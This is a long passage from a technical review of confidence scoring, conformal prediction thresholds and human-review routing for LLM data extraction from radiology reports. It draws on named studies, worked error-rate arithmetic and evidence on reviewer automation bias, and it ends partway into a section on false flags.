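### A test on coronary CT reports

*Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) compared ten confidence measures on coronary CT reports from the University of California, San Diego. Llama 3.3 70B recorded the narrowing of each main heart artery on a six-grade scale, and radiologists supplied the reference answers. The model graded 110 of 1,077 arteries incorrectly, 103 of them by only one grade.

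The best confidence measure was the gap between the two most probable tokens at the least certain point of the answer, but it was weak on its own, with an AUC of 0.58. A statistical model that used only the severity of the narrowing, the amount of calcium in the arteries and which artery was narrowed reached 0.805. Adding the token gap raised this to 0.862. The language model's stated confidence added very little.

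The practical benefit was modest. If staff had reviewed the less certain half of the arteries, they would have found 69 of the 110 errors, compared with about 55 in a random half. The error rate was about 13% in the less certain half and 8% in the other. Errors were also more common when the report's text about an artery was longer, so length may be a useful warning sign too.

The study also shows that high confidence in an extraction doesn't make the radiologist's finding any more likely to be true. In a smaller group of patients, radiologists had labelled the CT reports and doctors had also examined the arteries with a catheter, which is more reliable than CT. The CT report and the catheter examination disagreed about serious narrowing in 42 arteries, but the model had extracted the CT grade correctly for 38 of them.

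Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues studied only arteries for which the model had extracted a grade, so their results say nothing about omissions.

### CMR-EXTR

Confidence scores can also draw on medical knowledge. *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* describes CMR-EXTR, a system that extracts 52 measurements from cardiac MRI reports. Researchers at Ohio State University used GPT-OSS-20B to produce training answers for a much smaller model with about a billion parameters. On 220 test reports, the small model got 99.65% of the fields right, and every field right in 89.55% of the reports.

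The confidence score for each field is the average of three parts, each with a maximum of 1:

- **Distribution:** how close the value is to the normal range for that measurement.
- **Stability:** how well three slightly randomized runs agree.
- **Consistency:** how well the value fits with others in the report, using 22 formulas. For example, the ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) should equal the stroke volume divided by the volume of the full chamber.

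The researchers checked 100 values with scores below 0.7 and found that 42% were wrong. Of 100 randomly chosen values with scores above 0.7, 1% were wrong. These rates don't show what share of all errors would score below 0.7. Fewer than 1% of GPT-OSS-20B's values needed review. If 1% of values fell below the cut-off and both error rates held, 10,000 values would include 42 errors among the 100 flagged and 99 among the 9,900 not reviewed. Reviewers would see only about 30% of the errors. This estimate is very rough, since the 1% error rate comes from a single wrong value.

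Averaging the three parts also reduces the effect of each one on the overall score. If the model records an ejection fraction of 60% when the volumes in the same report imply 50%, the contradiction lowers the score by less than 0.06 under the published formula, so a normal-looking, stable value would easily pass. A hospital would do better to flag any clear contradiction, whatever the overall score.

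The score is least helpful for omissions, which made up 15 of the small model's 40 errors. If all three runs return "null", the code for a value that the report doesn't contain, the field gets the full stability score of 1. The score's other two parts default to 0.7 when the system has nothing to compare. If the system treats a null this way, the three parts average 0.8 and the field passes. The same weakness may affect the training data, because people reviewed only GPT-OSS-20B's low-scoring answers. If GPT-OSS-20B missed a measurement in all three runs, the small model could have been trained on that error.

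### Conformal thresholds on chest X-ray reports

The cut-off of 0.7 doesn't guarantee any particular error rate for scores above it. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can provide such a guarantee by using cases with known answers to set the cut-off. The model doesn't need to be well calibrated, but new cases must resemble the ones used to set the cut-off.

In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) applied conformal prediction to GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They used 100 chest X-ray reports in which physicians had marked anatomical terms and observations, and had labelled each observation as definitely present, definitely absent or uncertain.

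For each extracted phrase, or span, Shrestha and Kim calculate the confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If the phrase has *m* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ:

span confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, the geometric mean is 0.83. Using the mean prevents long phrases from scoring badly just because they are long, but it can also hide an uncertain token. With one token at 0.60 and nine at 0.99, the mean is 0.94. The San Diego measure avoids this problem by using the least certain point.

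They then convert the confidence to a score based on log-odds:

score = −ln(confidence ÷ (1 − confidence))

A higher score means more doubt. Confidence values of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost identical, but their scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The scores spread out the many confidence values near 1 without changing the order of the phrases.

The last step is choosing a threshold, which two versions of the work do differently. The first version sets it to keep at least 90% of the correct extractions. This sent only about 9% to 13% of extractions to human review, and Shrestha and Kim's July 2026 conference chapter reports the same range. But such a threshold can still accept many wrong extractions. In the first version, only 30.5% of GPT-4.1's uncertain observations were correct, and the threshold rejected 13.4% of these observations. Even if every rejected observation was wrong, only about 35% of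 the accepted ones were correct.

The second version, from March 2026, has a more useful target. For each category, it searches for a threshold at which false entries make up no more than a chosen share of the accepted extractions. Extractions that don't meet the threshold go to a person.

Both models were overconfident on the X-ray reports, and the new target was much harder to meet. With a limit of 5% false entries, the method rejected every extraction from both models. With a limit of 10%, it rejected 19.6% of Llama's extractions and 59.3% of GPT-4.1's. These included every uncertain observation from both models. The models had similar F1 scores, so the difference came mainly from how well their confidence scores separated correct extractions from incorrect ones. At the 10% limit, GPT-4.1 would need about three times as much review as Llama, which a hospital could not tell from accuracy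 alone.

Shrestha and Kim give an example of a confident error in which a model labels a finding "definitely present" although the radiologist wrote that it could not be excluded. Span confidence may partly explain this error, because a model can be nearly certain that the words "pulmonary embolism" appear in a report and still be wrong about whether the patient has one.

The method also needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. The first version lists the GPT-5 family and Claude Opus 4.6 as examples.

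### Does the guarantee hold?

With a limit of 10% false entries, at least 90% of the accepted extractions should be correct. The reported precision was 87.0% for one model and 87.6% for the other. A shortfall of this size in a small test could be due to chance, but the way the method sets its threshold makes a shortfall likely.

The method uses the error rate observed in the labelled cases and leaves no margin for sampling error. In this invented example, a hospital has checked extractions at three possible thresholds. The last column shows how high the true error rate could plausibly be, as a one-sided upper limit with 90% confidence.

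| Lowest confidence accepted | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80 | 4 | 5% | 9.7% |
| 0.95 | 130 | 13 | 10% | 14.3% |
| 0.90 | 160 | 24 | 15% | 19.3% |

A rule based on the observed error rate would choose 0.95, because exactly 10% of those extractions were wrong. But the true error rate is about as likely to be above 10% as below it. Choosing the most lenient threshold that passes makes a true rate above 10% more likely, since a threshold may pass only because the sample happened to contain few errors.

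Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, which Shrestha and Kim cite, include the missing margin. They require the upper limit, and not just the observed rate, to be below the target. Their simplest formula is:

observed error rate < α − √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2*n*)

Here α is the target, *n* is the number of labelled cases and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. With a target of 10%, 130 cases and a δ of 10%, the observed rate would have to be below 0.6%. Bates and colleagues present this formula only as an illustration. For answers that are either right or wrong, they recommend the exact calculation, which produced the upper limits in the table.

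Their method also requires that moving the threshold in the safe direction never increase the error. The share of false entries can increase, however, if a stricter threshold happens to remove mostly correct extractions. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this requirement by testing each threshold as a separate statistical hypothesis. One version starts with the strictest threshold, moves towards more lenient ones and stops at the first failure. In the example, 0.99 passes and 0.95 fails, so the hospital would accept 80 extractions instead of 130. If the target were 5%, even 0.99 would fail and a person would have to check everything.

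Both calculations also assume that the cases are independent, but extractions from the same report are not. If a radiologist writes in an unusual style, or a model misunderstands one "no" that applies to a list of findings, several extractions are wrong together. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, discuss the same problem with pupils in the same classroom, who tend to be alike. Ordinary conformal prediction may lose its guarantee when cases are related in this way.

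Correlation between errors in the same report can greatly reduce how much information a sample provides. Suppose 100 reports contain 20 extractions each, and the correlation is 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of extractions by 1 + (19 × 0.1), or 2.9, so the 2,000 extractions provide about as much information as 690 independent ones. Upper limits on the error rate would be too low if they were calculated as though all 2,000 were independent.

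Lee and colleagues' solution gives every group equal total weight, however many observations it contains. For extraction, each report would be a group. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends such methods to groups that are already partly observed, which could help a reviewer who has checked a few entries in a report decide how far to trust the rest.

Researchers should also keep all phrases from the same report together when they divide their data. In the first version of their paper, Shrestha and Kim describe splitting the extracted phrases, using 70% to set the threshold and 30% to test it. This can put phrases from the same report in both sets and make the test easier than one on new reports. They acknowledge that 100 reports is a small sample, particularly for uncertain observations, of which the physicians marked only 88.

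Even a valid guarantee usually applies only on average. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that easy cases can get more protection than promised and hard cases less, and that an exact guarantee for every individual case is impossible without strong assumptions. For example, a false-entry rate of 10% across extractions from limb X-ray and spine MRI reports could mean 5% for the X-ray reports and 40% for the MRI reports. Separate thresholds for each report type and field would help, but each threshold needs enough labelled examples.

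### When a model supplies the answers

Labelling enough examples by hand is expensive, so some researchers have a model do it. In *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data*, Kim, Foty and colleagues (2025) extracted medical information from the records of about 10,000 clinical visits at 898 practices, which between them used three record systems. A judge model checked the extractions, and a conformal threshold then limited the expected share of accepted extractions that were wrong.

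The study covers a far wider range of institutions than the 100 X-ray reports. But if the judge's verdicts set the threshold, the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. If the judge finds errors in 5% of the accepted extractions but misses a third of the incorrect ones, the true error rate is 7.5%. A larger sample doesn't fix this, so the hospital needs people to check some of the judge's verdicts, including extractions it approved.

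The choice of judge may also affect one of Shrestha and Kim's main findings. They report that GPT-4.1 was overconfident on radiology reports but mostly underconfident on official drug labels, and they attribute the reversal to the labels' standardized structure. That explanation is plausible, but the judge may also have contributed. Physicians had marked the radiology reports, whereas GPT-5-mini judged the drug-label extractions, and a lenient judge would overstate GPT-4.1's accuracy and so make it look underconfident. Shrestha and Kim acknowledge that the judge may be biased, but finding out how much of the reversal is real would require people to check a sample of the drug-label extractions.

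### Omitted findings have no score

All of these thresholds apply to extractions that a model has already made. In Shrestha and Kim's method, the model lists the phrases it finds. A phrase it misses has no tokens, probability or score, so a threshold can't flag it for review.

In the first version's results, the study's models had a sensitivity of 76.9% (GPT-4.1) and 72.4% (Llama 4 Maverick) for observations that were definitely present, so they missed or mislabeled roughly a quarter of them. A filter can't recover these observations and may hold back correct ones. If it holds back 10% of GPT-4.1's correct extractions, sensitivity falls to about 69% until a person reviews and restores them.

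A limit on false entries can encourage omissions, because a system that extracted only the most obvious finding in each report would easily meet it. A hospital would therefore be wrong to read a guarantee of "at most 10% error" as a limit on missed findings.

### Giving empty fields a score

A fixed schema lets some omissions be scored, because a model that must enter a status for every field also produces probabilities for the statuses it didn't choose. For the lung nodule in the invented chest CT report, it might give "not mentioned" 80%, "present" 18% and "absent" 2%. The record would still show "not mentioned", but if "present" normally gets less than 1% in reports without a nodule, 18% is a good reason to check the report.

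The hospital can then choose a threshold based on sensitivity. It collects 99 reports that describe a nodule and ranks them by the probability the model gave to "present". If the fifth-lowest probability is 12%, the system records a nodule or asks for a review whenever "present" gets at least 12%. If the next report with a nodule comes from the same mix of reports, there is at most a 5% chance that the model's probability for "present" will fall below the threshold.

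That 5% is an average over possible samples, so the threshold from any one set of 99 reports could miss more than 5%. For a stronger guarantee, the hospital could collect 300 independent reports with a nodule and use the lowest probability among them as the threshold. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, it could be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. Bates and colleagues' framework also suits this target, because lowering the threshold never causes more misses.

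The new threshold also produces more false alarms. If 2% of 10,000 reports describe a nodule and the threshold flags 10% of the rest, staff will have to check 980 reports that don't describe one. *Act or Defer*, a study of models that make predictions from health records, suggests one way to make the checking easier. Its method accepts some predictions under an error limit and returns a short list of possible answers for the others. For extraction, a reviewer might see "present or not mentioned" for the nodule and know what to look for.

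None of this helps if the model misses a nodule and gives "present" a probability of 0.1%, the same as for a report without one. The threshold would have to be so low to catch such cases that it would flag nearly every report. The hospital would at least discover this when it set the threshold, and could then stop relying on the score for that field.

Scoring each field also can't reveal a finding that has no field, or one in a section that the software removed before the model saw the report. A check for these missed findings would have to start from the original text. For example, a second model could check each sentence of the full report and flag every abnormal finding that has no matching entry in the record. It might miss the same sentences as the first model, so people would still have to read some of the reports in which neither model found anything.

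## Deciding which reports a person must read

Most hospitals cannot check every extracted record against its report, so they need rules for choosing which ones a person checks. Under mandatory review, nobody may use a chosen record until someone has checked it. Selective automation means accepting the rest without this check.

Most rules for choosing which reports a person must read work from the model's extracted record, so they are good at finding false entries but often miss omissions. For example, a rule that sends every recorded pulmonary embolism to a reviewer will not flag a report if the model left the embolism out of the record.

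### Four triggers

A trigger is a condition that sends a record to review. These are the four main types, with examples from the invented chest CT report.

| Trigger | Example | Catches | Lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (a critical or hedged finding) | "cannot exclude a small pulmonary embolism" | False alarms about serious findings, misread hedging | A critical finding that the model left out |
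| Failed validity check | Effusion on the left in the findings, on the right in the impression | Contradictions, impossible values, invented quotations | Plausible errors, such as an aorta of 38 mm instead of 42 mm |
| Low confidence | Nodule "not mentioned", but with an 18% probability of "present" | Borderline and unstable answers | Confident mistakes |
| Random selection | Any record that raised no flag | Every type of error | Most individual errors, because the sample is small |

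A content trigger requires a person to review any report with a specified finding, however confident the model is. SEER's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), a manual for American cancer registries, describes one in routine use. Software codes many of the pathology reports that reach the registries, but a person always reviews those with certain combinations of tumour site and tissue type.

Hedged findings need to trigger human review because models handle them less reliably. In *Automated Extraction of Unstructured Post-SBRT Toxicity Data from Radiology Reports* (2026), a study of patients who had received high-dose radiotherapy, rib fractures were fairly easy to extract because radiologists usually stated them outright. Performance was worse on reports with uncertain language. For cancer growth in or near the treated area, counting every "maybe" as "no" gave the best results and missed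 no true cases. Reviewing the "maybe" answers would therefore have found no extra cancers in that sample, but a hospital can't know whether the same is true of its own reports until people have read some of them.

Content triggers can also use the text of the report. Software can search for "cannot exclude" near a critical term, or send a person every report of a type that failed validation. These triggers still work when the model has omitted the finding.

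Validity checks take little effort, and Li and colleagues would rely on them for dates and numbers, where many of the model's errors broke a rule that software can test. They argue that reviewing every field equally is unnecessary and inefficient, and would require review only for fields that need interpretation. But 176 of the 185 fields in their endometriosis schema held clinical categories or free text, so this policy would exempt very few. A hospital would have to narrow the requirement to interpretive fields that affect treatment. Li and colleagues also suggest full review for reports with an unusual structure, because a reviewer who is used to occasional errors may overlook a record in which a third of the fields are wrong.

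Confidence triggers need a threshold for each field, set with the methods in the previous section. The more fields a schema has, the more records will be flagged. If each of eight fields has an independent 5% chance of falling below its threshold, 34% of records will have at least one flag. With 185 fields and a 1% chance for each, 84% will. Showing reviewers only the flagged field and the relevant passage keeps the work manageable, but they are then unlikely to notice an omission elsewhere in the report.

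### Routing logic

The triggers can be combined like this:

```
for each signed report:
    record  = extract(report)
    reasons = empty list

    if there is no valid output, or this report type failed validation:
        add "read in full"
    if a critical field is "present" or "uncertain":
        add "critical"
    if the text has a hedging phrase near a critical term:
        add "hedged"
    if a validity check fails:
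        add "failed check"
    if a field's confidence is below its threshold:
        add "low confidence"
    if a second search of the text finds something the record lacks:
        add "possible omission"

    if reasons is empty:
        release the record, marked "not reviewed"
        with probability 5%, also add it to the audit list
    else:
        hold the record, marked "awaiting review"
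        set a deadline to suit the most urgent reason
        add it to the review queue

when the queue is too long to meet its deadlines:
    call in extra reviewers
    review the most urgent records first and postpone audits
    warn users that records are late
    leave all thresholds unchanged

when a deadline passes:
    if the record may involve a critical finding:
        send the report to the responsible doctor, marked "unchecked"
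        telephone if the doctor does not confirm receipt
    else:
        alert the supervisor
    keep the record on hold
```

The "awaiting review" label matters because, without it, a held record would look the same as a report with no findings. A coordinator searching for lung nodules on a busy day needs to see that 60 reports are still in the queue.

Loosening the thresholds to shrink a full queue increases the number of missed errors by an amount nobody has measured. A hospital that expects surges should validate a second group of settings in advance. Staff can postpone audits during a surge but shouldn't cancel them, or the audits will cover only quiet weeks.

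A missed deadline must never release a record automatically. But holding back a possible critical finding is also dangerous, so the logic sends the doctor the radiologist's original report instead.

The American registries use a simpler version. According to SEER, software codes a report automatically if the model is highly confident about the whole report. If the model is confident only about each field separately, the software codes most reports and sends staff a random sample, which SEER's *NCI-DOE Tools* (2023) puts at 10%. All other reports go to a person, including any with an invalid code. Hanson (2024), in *AI in Medicine*, reports that the system coded about 32% of pathology reports with more than 98% accuracy, so even this mature system left about two-thirds to people.

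Its weak point is an earlier step, in which another program decides whether a report concerns a cancer that the registry collects. Rejected reports update the patient's follow-up information and then leave the workflow. The random sample comes from coded reports, so it can't reveal a cancer whose report the program wrongly rejected, although the registry may still learn of the case from a hospital's submission. The manual also says that these programs can't yet process imaging reports, which staff code by hand where a registry needs them.

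### RadAnnotate

In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) tested selective automation on chest X-ray reports. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, each to find one type of entity (a labelled word or phrase). The four types were anatomy, observations definitely present, observations definitely absent and uncertain observations.

For each entity type, they looked for the lowest confidence threshold that reached a target score. The system accepted a report without review only if at least 90% of its extracted entities passed their thresholds, or 95% under a stricter rule. Depending on the settings, it accepted about 55% to 90% of reports, and these had match scores of 0.86 to 0.92. The rejected reports scored 0.71 to 0.78, so the confidence scores separated easier from harder text.

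The match score counts omissions and false entries equally:

match score = correct entities ÷ (correct entities + false entries + omissions)

If the models miss one of a report's 13 entities and extract the rest correctly, the score is 0.92, whether the missing entity is "lungs" or "pneumothorax". That may be acceptable for producing training data, which is what Shetty and colleagues designed the system for. In clinical use, a score of 0.92 would mean that about one entity in 12 was missing or wrong, with no indication of how many of these errors were serious.

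The results for observations that were definitely present are more informative. At the strict threshold, precision was 97.8% but sensitivity was 76.4%. For every 1,000 such observations, the model would find 764, miss 236 and make about 17 false entries. Some misses may be harmless disagreements about where a phrase begins or ends, but these normally produce a false entry too, and with only about 17 false entries, they can't explain many of the 236. The model for uncertain observations may have picked up some of the others.

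The acceptance rule can't detect these misses because it counts only extracted entities. A report with five findings passes if the models extract four of them with high confidence.

Uncertain observations never reached any of the target scores. Shetty and colleagues say they therefore sent every report containing one to a person. However, their final results list a threshold of zero for this type, which would let all of them through.

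The published share of reports automated, 55% to 90%, is also doubtful because the 255 "reports" in the results must be sentences. The test collection had only 100 reports, which the researchers split into 511 sentences, using 256 to set the thresholds and 255 for the final test. A report has about five sentences. If all five had to pass independently, the system would accept about 58% of full reports at the most lenient setting and 5% at the strict one. The true figures are probably higher, because sentences from the same report aren't independent and the rule allows an occasional failure in a long report, but they could still be well below the published ones.

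### The Heidelberg study

Fink and colleagues also used a trigger, but sent the failures to a language model instead of a person. In their 2,923 templated pulmonary embolism reports, each with 14 fields, the exact-match rules described earlier failed on 769 fields in 420 reports. Only those reports went to the model, which reduced model calls by 85.6%.

The researchers tested 22 models in this hybrid system. Median accuracy was 99.8%, and processing all the reports took about an hour, compared with 32 hours for one radiologist. Running rules first is clearly efficient on templated reports, but two features of the study inflate the accuracy figure.

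The reference standard included the rules' own output. *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, a companion paper, confirms that fields the rules didn't flag kept their extracted values in the reference standard. There were 40,007 of these, or 98.1% of the fields scored. The hybrid passed the same values through unchanged, so the study could not count any of them as wrong. An accuracy of 99.8% implies about 80 errors, all among the other 769 fields, so the hybrid was right about 89% of the time on the fields that tested it.

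The audit of 400 accepted fields found no errors, but by the rule of three, up to 0.75% of accepted fields, or about 300, could still be wrong. The auditors drew their sample only from reports in which every field had passed. They opened a report only when the rules disagreed with a radiologist's earlier answer, so they could not have found an error that the rules and the radiologist shared.

The other problem is that neither the language model nor the radiologists who settled failures checked the fields that the rules left empty. The rules marked 146 fields as missing because they found no information, and the accuracy figures exclude these fields. In 97 cases, the missing field was the location of the clot in a report of a confirmed or suspected embolism, which affected about 11% of such reports. The radiologists who wrote these reports may have given no location. But if one of them wrote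 it in an unexpected place and the rules missed it, the study would not have counted the omission. A hospital that copies this design should have a person read any report with an embolism but no extracted location.

### Searching the unflagged reports

Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 reports a day, 20 of which contain a critical finding. The system finds 19 and raises 31 false alarms, so staff have 50 flagged reports to read. The other 950 include one missed finding.

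If staff also read a random 50 of the 950 unflagged reports each day, they have about a 5% chance of catching that day's missed finding. After 20 days, the system will have missed 20 findings. The audit will probably have caught at least one of them, but there is about a one in three chance that it will have caught none. Staff would need to read 475 unflagged reports a day to have an even chance of catching each miss.

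The audit is much better for measuring the system's sensitivity. Over 250 days, it would find about 13 of the 250 missed findings, and from those the hospital could estimate that sensitivity was between about 92% and 97%. A single day or week of auditing would be too short to give a useful estimate.

To catch more misses, the hospital could run a keyword search or a second model over all 950 unflagged reports and have staff read whatever it flags. Suppose the second model is as good as the first, and the keyword search finds 80% of critical findings but also flags one in ten reports that contain none, often because the radiologist mentioned a condition to rule it out. If the errors are unrelated to the first model's, either check should catch most of the misses. But some reports may be so oddly worded that every automated check fails on them, and the first model's misses will tend to be in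 those reports.

| Daily check on 950 unflagged reports | Extra reports to read | Chance of catching the miss if errors are unrelated | If half the misses defeat every automated check | If 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 50 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Keyword search | 95 | 80% | 41% | 8% |
| Second model | 30 | 95% | 49% | 10% |

Even in the last column, the second model catches more misses than a random audit and requires less reading. But only the audit is equally likely to find each miss, whatever its cause, so the hospital needs the audit to find out which column describes its situation.

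Keyword filters can miss a lot, and one that works well for one finding may be ten times worse for another. *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis* reports a check of all the CT reports that a keyword filter had labelled negative. The check found a recurrence in one of 486 and metastases in 19 of 953. Metastases are more common after cancer surgery than critical findings are in the example, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the example's.

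There is little direct evidence on how often two models omit the same finding. The three ruptures that all four models missed in the aneurysm study are a tiny sample, but research on other tasks also finds that models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement was higher for more accurate models and slightly higher for models from the same company.

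A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined 15 models this way and got 84.3% of legal questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A hospital can make some use of this by sending a report to a person whenever any model finds something. The benefit would be smaller than 98.4% suggests, because one of 15 models will sometimes pick the right answer by luck, and each extra model adds false alarms.

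*Whole body CT attenuation and volume charts from routine clinical scans* used several models to cross-check only the disputed findings. This approach also fails to detect findings that all the models missed.

### Choosing how much to review

A hospital can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, but each further reduction tends to add more false alarms than the last. In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to pick out pathology reports that the Kentucky Cancer Registry needed, using three settings that penalised misses to different degrees. Their test set was unusually large, with 154,580 relevant reports and 263,586 others. The counts here are calculated from rounded percentages.

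| Penalty for a miss | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Relevant reports missed | Other reports to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.4% | 2.1% | 3,710 | 5,540 |
| 15 times normal | 0.3% | 9.7% | 460 | 25,570 |
| 30 times normal | 0.2% | 12.8% | 310 | 33,740 |

Moving from the normal penalty to 15 times normal adds about six readings for each additional relevant report found. Moving from 15 to 30 times adds roughly 50, although rounding makes that figure very approximate. Hands and colleagues had decided to use the setting with the lowest miss rate that kept false alarms below 10%, which was the middle one. This is a sensible way to match the threshold to the available staff, provided the hospital first decides what miss rate it can tolerate. If the staff can't handle the resulting workload, the hospital should add staff or narrow the system's use.

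The miss rate was low overall, but it also differed between cancers. It was 0.01% for breast cancer, 0.05% for lung cancer, and highest for rare sites such as the tongue and gums. A random audit would include very few reports on these rare cancers, so a hospital with the same problem should audit rare findings separately.

The true miss rate may be higher than 0.3%, because an older model had rejected about half the test reports and no person had labelled them. If both models missed a cancer, the study counted the result as correct. The same problem arose in Heidelberg on a smaller scale.

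### Review of everything, something or nothing

Some researchers want a person to check every record. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* proposes returning all extracted data for a radiologist to review. In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, Hart and Bergamaschi (2026) call human verification essential because the seven models they tested had recall of only 61.8% to 87.7%.

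Hart and Bergamaschi studied breast cancer pathology reports, which describe tissue under standard headings, so their figures don't apply directly to radiology. They also counted wrong values as misses, so the true omission rate was probably lower. They couldn't measure false entries because their reference standard listed only information that was in the reports.

Their conclusion is still right for the systems they tested. The best model failed on 820 fields in 90 reports, or about nine per report, so nearly every record probably needed correcting. Selective automation is of little use when hardly any records are correct. The argument is weaker for a system that extracts one well-validated field from one type of report. The same models were 93.8% to 99.0% accurate on artificial test cases, so high accuracy in a demonstration may not carry over to real reports.

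The main objection to reviewing every report is that it removes most of the benefit of automation. To find omissions, a reviewer has to read the whole report, which takes nearly as long as filling in the record by hand. At the Basel coders' pace of two minutes per report, checking 1,000 reports a day would take about 33 person-hours. Reviewers also miss errors, as the next section explains. Full review makes most sense for a small clinic or a clinical trial, where there are few reports and each record matters.

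Selective automation predates today's language models. *Selective prediction for extracting unstructured clinical data* (Swaminathan, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) used simple statistical models to extract four items from pathology reports and left uncertain cases to people. This reduced manual work by 57% to 95%, with sensitivity above 91% for every item. Cancer registries also normally keep people involved. In *Automated data collection in cancer care*, a survey of registries in the UK and Europe, 12 of the 15 that used automation said people took part in the process, and only one automated every registration.

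For research, it can be reasonable to leave most records unread. Vishwanathan and colleagues read only 471 of the 9,622 reports that their model screened. Similarly, the US health department's inventory of AI systems lists the registry software, under *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*, as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting. But such judgements hold only for the stated use. If researchers later use the same records to decide which patients to call back for a scan, an omission could harm someone, so the records need the same review as a follow-up worklist.

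Of the three options, only selective automation is practical for clinical use in a large hospital, and only if it includes a search of the unflagged reports. In the example, reviewers would read at most 225 reports a day, which would take seven and a half hours. This total covers the flagged reports, those added by the keyword search and second model, and the random audit. If half the missed findings also get past every automated check, about 120 of the year's 5,000 critical findings would still go unnoticed, even if the reviewers made no mistakes. If radiologists also telephone about critical findings and 5% of those calls fail, both safeguards would miss about six patients a year, assuming the two kinds of failure are unrelated.

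## How well human reviewers catch extraction errors

Sending a doubtful record to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring how many errors reviewers catch in records extracted from radiology reports. The best evidence comes from studies of people who checked data extracted from other medical documents and of doctors who received wrong advice from AI.

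### Checking extracted data

The most useful figures come from *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, which tested an extraction tool on eye patients' charts. The tool alone was 96.5% accurate on basic items such as surgery dates, and people working with its help reached 98.9%. On advanced items such as complications after surgery, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 95.6%. Human review removed about 69% of the errors on basic items and about 40% on advanced ones. These are net figures, because reviewers sometimes change a correct value to a wrong one. People working without the tool were less accurate, at 82.3% overall.

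Human review helped less in *Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence System for Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Screening*, an older study of software that matches breast cancer patients to clinical trials. Accuracy rose from 87.6% without a human check to 90.6% after research staff checked the extracted patient details, so the check removed about a quarter of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may have come from the matching step, which the staff didn't check.

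In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, two people each extracted data from five research papers by hand and corrected a model's output for another five. They did better with the model's output, but two people are far too few to estimate how often reviewers catch extraction errors.

An overall catch rate doesn't show whether reviewers restore missing values as reliably as they correct wrong ones. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model's most common error was to enter "not specified" when the source paper contained the information. If reviewers are worse at spotting these omissions, the overall rate will overstate how often they catch them.

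### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A reviewer follows wrong advice when approving a false entry, and fails to act when approving an empty field without reading the report.

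*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained over-reliance on automation as a problem of attention. People have limited attention and give less of it to a task that a machine seems to do well. A reviewer who has just approved 99 correct records has good reason to expect the next to be correct, and will probably read it faster. Psychologists have found a similar effect in visual search, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

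*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
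|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Errors in a language model's advice can also mislead doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The difference was probably larger on the three cases with faulty advice, since the other three had no planted errors. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. About 70% chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

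These experiments are an imperfect guide to extraction. Checking a value against a sentence is easier than making a diagnosis, so extraction errors should be easier to catch. But the researchers made 30% to 50% of the suggestions wrong, and reviewers who see errors that often may become more suspicious than someone checking mostly correct records.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) has a more realistic error rate. Eight pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help, and the AI was wrong in only 120 of them. In 12 of those, the researchers judged that a pathologist had done worse by adopting the wrong prediction. This is reassuring, but the pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they may have got some of those cases wrong without help too. They also had to make a diagnosis from the slide, whereas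 a reviewer who approves a completed record may never read the report properly.

### Queues full of false flags

When errors are rare, the review queue also fills with false flags. Two studies give figures for a related task, finding mistakes that radiologists made in their own reports, where the same arithmetic applies.

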